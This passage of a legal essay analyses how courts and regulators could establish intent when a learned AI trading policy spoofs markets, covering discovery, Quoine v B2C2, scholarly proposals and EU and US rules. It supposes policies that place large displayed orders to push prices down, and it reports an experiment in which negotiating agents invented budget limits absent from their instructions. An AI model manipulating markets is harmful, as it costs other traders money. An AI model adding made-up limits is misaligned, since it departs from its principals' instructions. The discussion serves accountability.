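In a civil case, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronic information. Requests must be proportionate to the case, and a judge can protect trade secrets, for example by requiring the expert to examine the network on an isolated computer. In a criminal case, defendants can inspect relevant material that the government holds, but the government has no general duty to obtain a network it doesn't hold. A trader who has left the firm may therefore need a subpoena to get the policy that could clear them.

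If a firm retrains its policy every night and keeps only the newest version, the network that placed a suspect order in March will not exist in June. Parties must preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but the firm may have overwritten the network by then. Under Rule 37(e), a civil court can order measures to make up for the loss of electronic evidence. It can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it meant to deprive its opponent of it.

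Regulators have less access than these methods need. In 2015 the CFTC proposed rules on automated trading that would have required firms to keep their source code available for inspection, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020. In the EU, regulators can demand a description of a firm's trading strategies and parameters, and high-frequency traders must keep records of every order and cancellation. An investigator could not train a probe with only these descriptions and records.

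A firm that uses a commercial language model to trade usually has the prompts and outputs but not the weights, and the vendor may show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. An investigator looking for the cause of a trading order would need the vendor's help and the exact version of the model.

### From a policy to a person

Even if an expert proves that a policy displays large orders to lower the price, no general rule of US law attributes that purpose to the people who trained or ran the policy. Prosecutors would need evidence about those people, and the policy may be only part of that evidence.

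Design instructions are the most direct evidence of a person's purpose. Coscia asked his programmer for programs that would place decoy orders, and his guilt did not depend on whether the programs had a purpose of their own. The same would hold for someone who told a language model to push the price down before buying. Examining the network could confirm that it followed the instruction, but the instruction is already evidence of what the person wanted.

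**The choice of reward** is sometimes informative. A reward for profit shows little, because nearly every trading firm wants profit. But suppose the developers subtract five ticks for each contract that trades in a large displayed order, and nothing for contracts in small ones. That reward is designed to discourage trades in the large orders, much as Coscia's cancellation rules were. An inventory penalty like the one in the model by Cartea and colleagues also discourages large purchases and sales, but it applies to inventory from any order and serves the ordinary aim of limiting risk.

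**Continued use after an audit** could connect people to a policy's manipulation even if they never asked for it. Suppose an audit finds that a policy earns $10 million a year but would earn only $1 million without its large displays. The difference comes from the price falls the displays cause. The managers could switch off the displays, but they keep them running. They would have no reason to do so if they were guaranteed the extra $9 million without the displays. By the counterfactual test, the managers now intend the price falls as a means to profit.

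The argument would be weaker if the displays earned only $10,000 and removing them took months of work. The managers might then have tolerated a side effect, which would show knowledge but not purpose. Knowledge they gained in March also cannot prove their intent in February. It is unsettled how a court would apply "intent to cancel" to managers who never see individual orders, even if they know the policy cancels nearly all the large ones.

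The difference between A and C matters much less for this argument than for establishing the policy's own purpose. Managers can exploit a reflex as deliberately as a plan, just as Coscia exploited programs that apparently made no forecasts. The prosecution would still have to rule out explanation B, that the large orders were ordinary quotes, and prove that the managers understood the audit.

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to have believed a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts may infer awareness when developers or deployers decline to stress-test an opaque system although suitable tests exist. That inference is doubtful if a firm never thought of running a test, but stronger if a manager cancelled an audit after an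 early warning about spoofing. Even then, wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, and would not by itself prove purpose where an offence requires it.

**Failure to supervise** requires no intent, so proving it establishes neglect without showing that anyone meant to move a price. The CFTC's Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise diligently how their staff and agents handle trading accounts. In 2017 Citigroup Global Markets agreed to pay $25 million over spoofing by its traders and its failure to supervise them. A firm that let staff deploy a policy without checking its order cancellations could face a similar charge.

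Federal criminal law generally attributes an employee's offence to the company if the employee was acting within the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Under this rule, the company is liable only if someone has committed the offence. Gervais and Nay point out that courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew. For example, one employee might know that the policy cancels its large orders, and another that its profit depends on price falls. Courts have been more reluctant to piece together a specific intent in this way.

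### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine v B2C2

A Singapore case shows how a court can choose whose state of mind matters when two programs trade with each other. In April 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine cut its market-making program off from outside prices and left the order book nearly empty. The exchange's software then began closing customers' loss-making positions at whatever price was available. The trading firm B2C2 had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when market data ran short, and its program sold ether at about that price, roughly 250 times the market rate.

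Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake, a defence that depended on what B2C2 knew about the mistake. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew, because B2C2's program was deterministic and did only what he had written it to do. The judges asked whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades took place, he had realised that anyone accepting the fallback price must be mistaken, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

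The majority's approach suits Coscia's programs better than a learned policy. A trained network can also be deterministic, always producing the same order from the same inputs, but no programmer chose that response. The people who selected its reward and training data might not have foreseen the order, so a court that examined their knowledge could conclude that nobody knew anything relevant. Mance's approach avoids this, but it can attribute knowledge to a firm whose staff never had it, which would be hard to justify in a criminal trial.

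*Quoine* was a contract case and does not bind American courts, but its time frame is still helpful because it covers the period between programming and trading. For a learned policy, that period would include the tests before deployment and any audit afterwards.

### Replacing, measuring or constructing intent

Yavar Bathaee argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that intent rules fail for opaque systems. If a firm asks only for profit and the policy learns to spoof, the firm may not have intended or foreseen the spoofing, and a court may be unable to determine why the policy did it. This would give firms an incentive to choose systems that nobody understands. Bathaee proposed a sliding scale that adjusts the tests for intent and causation according to how transparent the system is and how closely people supervise it. Barr, Rauterberg,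 Shearer and Wellman raise the same concern about manipulation law.

Their case is strongest for a policy's first weeks of trading, when a firm can honestly be ignorant of what the policy does. It weakens with time because a manipulative strategy has to be repeated to earn much, and repetition produces records that the firm can examine. Networks are also less opaque than in 2018, although no one has shown that the available methods can reliably identify a trading policy's purpose.

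Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would avoid the question. Gervais and Nay quote their view that AI programs resemble agents that lack intentions but "create risks of harm to people". The law can ascribe an intention to whoever is responsible, or hold people to an objective standard, usually reasonableness. Other traders lose the same amount whether a policy plans a price fall or causes it by reflex, and the deployer is well placed to prevent the fall. An objective standard also keeps a firm from gaining a legal advantage by replacing a human trader with software.

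This approach works even if Ayres and Balkin are wrong and some policies do have purposes, because it regulates the people who create the risk. However, a court would still need to understand the policy. An honest seller's offers can also lower the price, so the court would have to distinguish B from the other two explanations before deciding whether the firm had behaved unreasonably. Negligence also does not carry the blame that justifies prison for intentional fraud.

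The opposite response is to measure intention directly. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test, which scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features and takes the average:

FIT = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

P stands for purpose, F for foresight, V for volition (starting actions unprompted), T for commitment over time and C for coherence. A score of at least 3.6 puts a system in the highest of five levels, where oversight should be strictest. Such a scale lets developers act before any harm occurs, for instance by limiting how far ahead a system plans or how long it remembers.

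The score would not establish that a system intended to spoof, though, because the test measures how much a system behaves like an intentional agent in general, not whether it intends one particular outcome. An honest market maker that plans carefully might score 2 for volition and 4 on everything else, giving an average of 3.6, which falls in the highest level. A policy that spoofs by reflex might score 2 each for purpose, commitment and coherence, 1 for volition and 0 for foresight, an average of 1.4. Averaging can also hide a missing element, since a system with no foresight but full marks elsewhere scores 3.2. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal for governance, and it has no known error rate for a court to consider.

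A fourth position treats machine intention as a legal fiction that courts may assume because it is useful. Its best support comes from corporate law, where courts convict companies of crimes that require intent even though companies have no minds. Similarly, in contract law, an agreement that a firm's software made without human review can bind the firm.

Gervais and Nay accept only part of this. They regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, so they see no need to discover whether a machine "really" intends anything. But they reject the claim that AI behaviour is irrelevant to intent, and propose treating it as intentional for particular legal purposes when it has the features from which courts infer purpose in people. In one of their experiments, an agent had to build a server while the researchers introduced faults, and it never switched to a different goal in 50 trials.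 In another, agents negotiating over software invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

These results are useful evidence of what deployers can now foresee, but weaker evidence about learned purposes, because the researchers had told the agents what to achieve. A trading policy rewarded for profit is given no such instruction, and the dispute is over which outcomes it pursues along the way.

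A fiction would also be most dangerous where the dispute over purpose matters most, because a court that attributed a policy's supposed intention to a trader would be assuming the element that the prosecution has to prove. Gervais and Nay would instead hold people criminally responsible for recklessly deploying a system, though they regard civil or regulatory penalties as often more suitable.

### Rules about effects and recklessness

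EU law prohibits some market manipulation without requiring proof of intent. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and orders that are likely to secure an abnormal or artificial price. It expressly includes algorithmic orders and their cancellation. A firm has a defence if it shows that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has formally accepted. In *IMC Securities* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held under an earlier law that a price need not remain artificial for any minimum time.

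The 200-contract order could therefore break the rule under both A and C, if it made supply look larger than it was. The firm placed the order through its software, so the regulator would not have to find a programmer who wanted the price to fall. The maximum fine for a company is at least 15% of its annual turnover.

Purpose still matters to some extent. A large sell order is a misleading signal only if it misrepresents someone's willingness to sell, and the EU's description of spoofing refers to orders with "no intention to be executed". When a learned policy places the order, a regulator could instead ask whether the policy would let it trade in any realistic circumstances. The honest seller would pass this test, because the supply is real even though it lowers the price. EU law requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional, so criminal trials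 again raise the problem of whose intention counts.

US law has narrower alternatives to intent. Recklessness is enough under the CFTC's Regulation 180.1. It means departing so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing. The part of the Dodd-Frank Act that prohibits spoofing also prohibits trading that shows reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when exchanges set settlement prices.

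| Rule | Whose state of mind matters | Does it matter whether the policy is type A or type C? |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing offence | A person who intended to cancel | Only as indirect evidence about that person |
| US Regulation 180.1 | A person who was at least reckless | Only as indirect evidence about that person |
| EU Article 12, misleading orders | Nobody's, although the degree of responsibility affects the penalty | No, if the signal was misleading |
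| EU criminal offence | A person who acted intentionally | Only as indirect evidence about that person |

A preliminary audit that put the chance of spoofing at 40%, followed by months of unchanged trading, could be enough to support a recklessness charge against the managers in the earlier example, if they read the audit and had no good reason to continue. An investigator would not need to show that they wanted the price to fall. The same audit would be poor evidence of intent, because the managers could have hoped that the policy was not spoofing.
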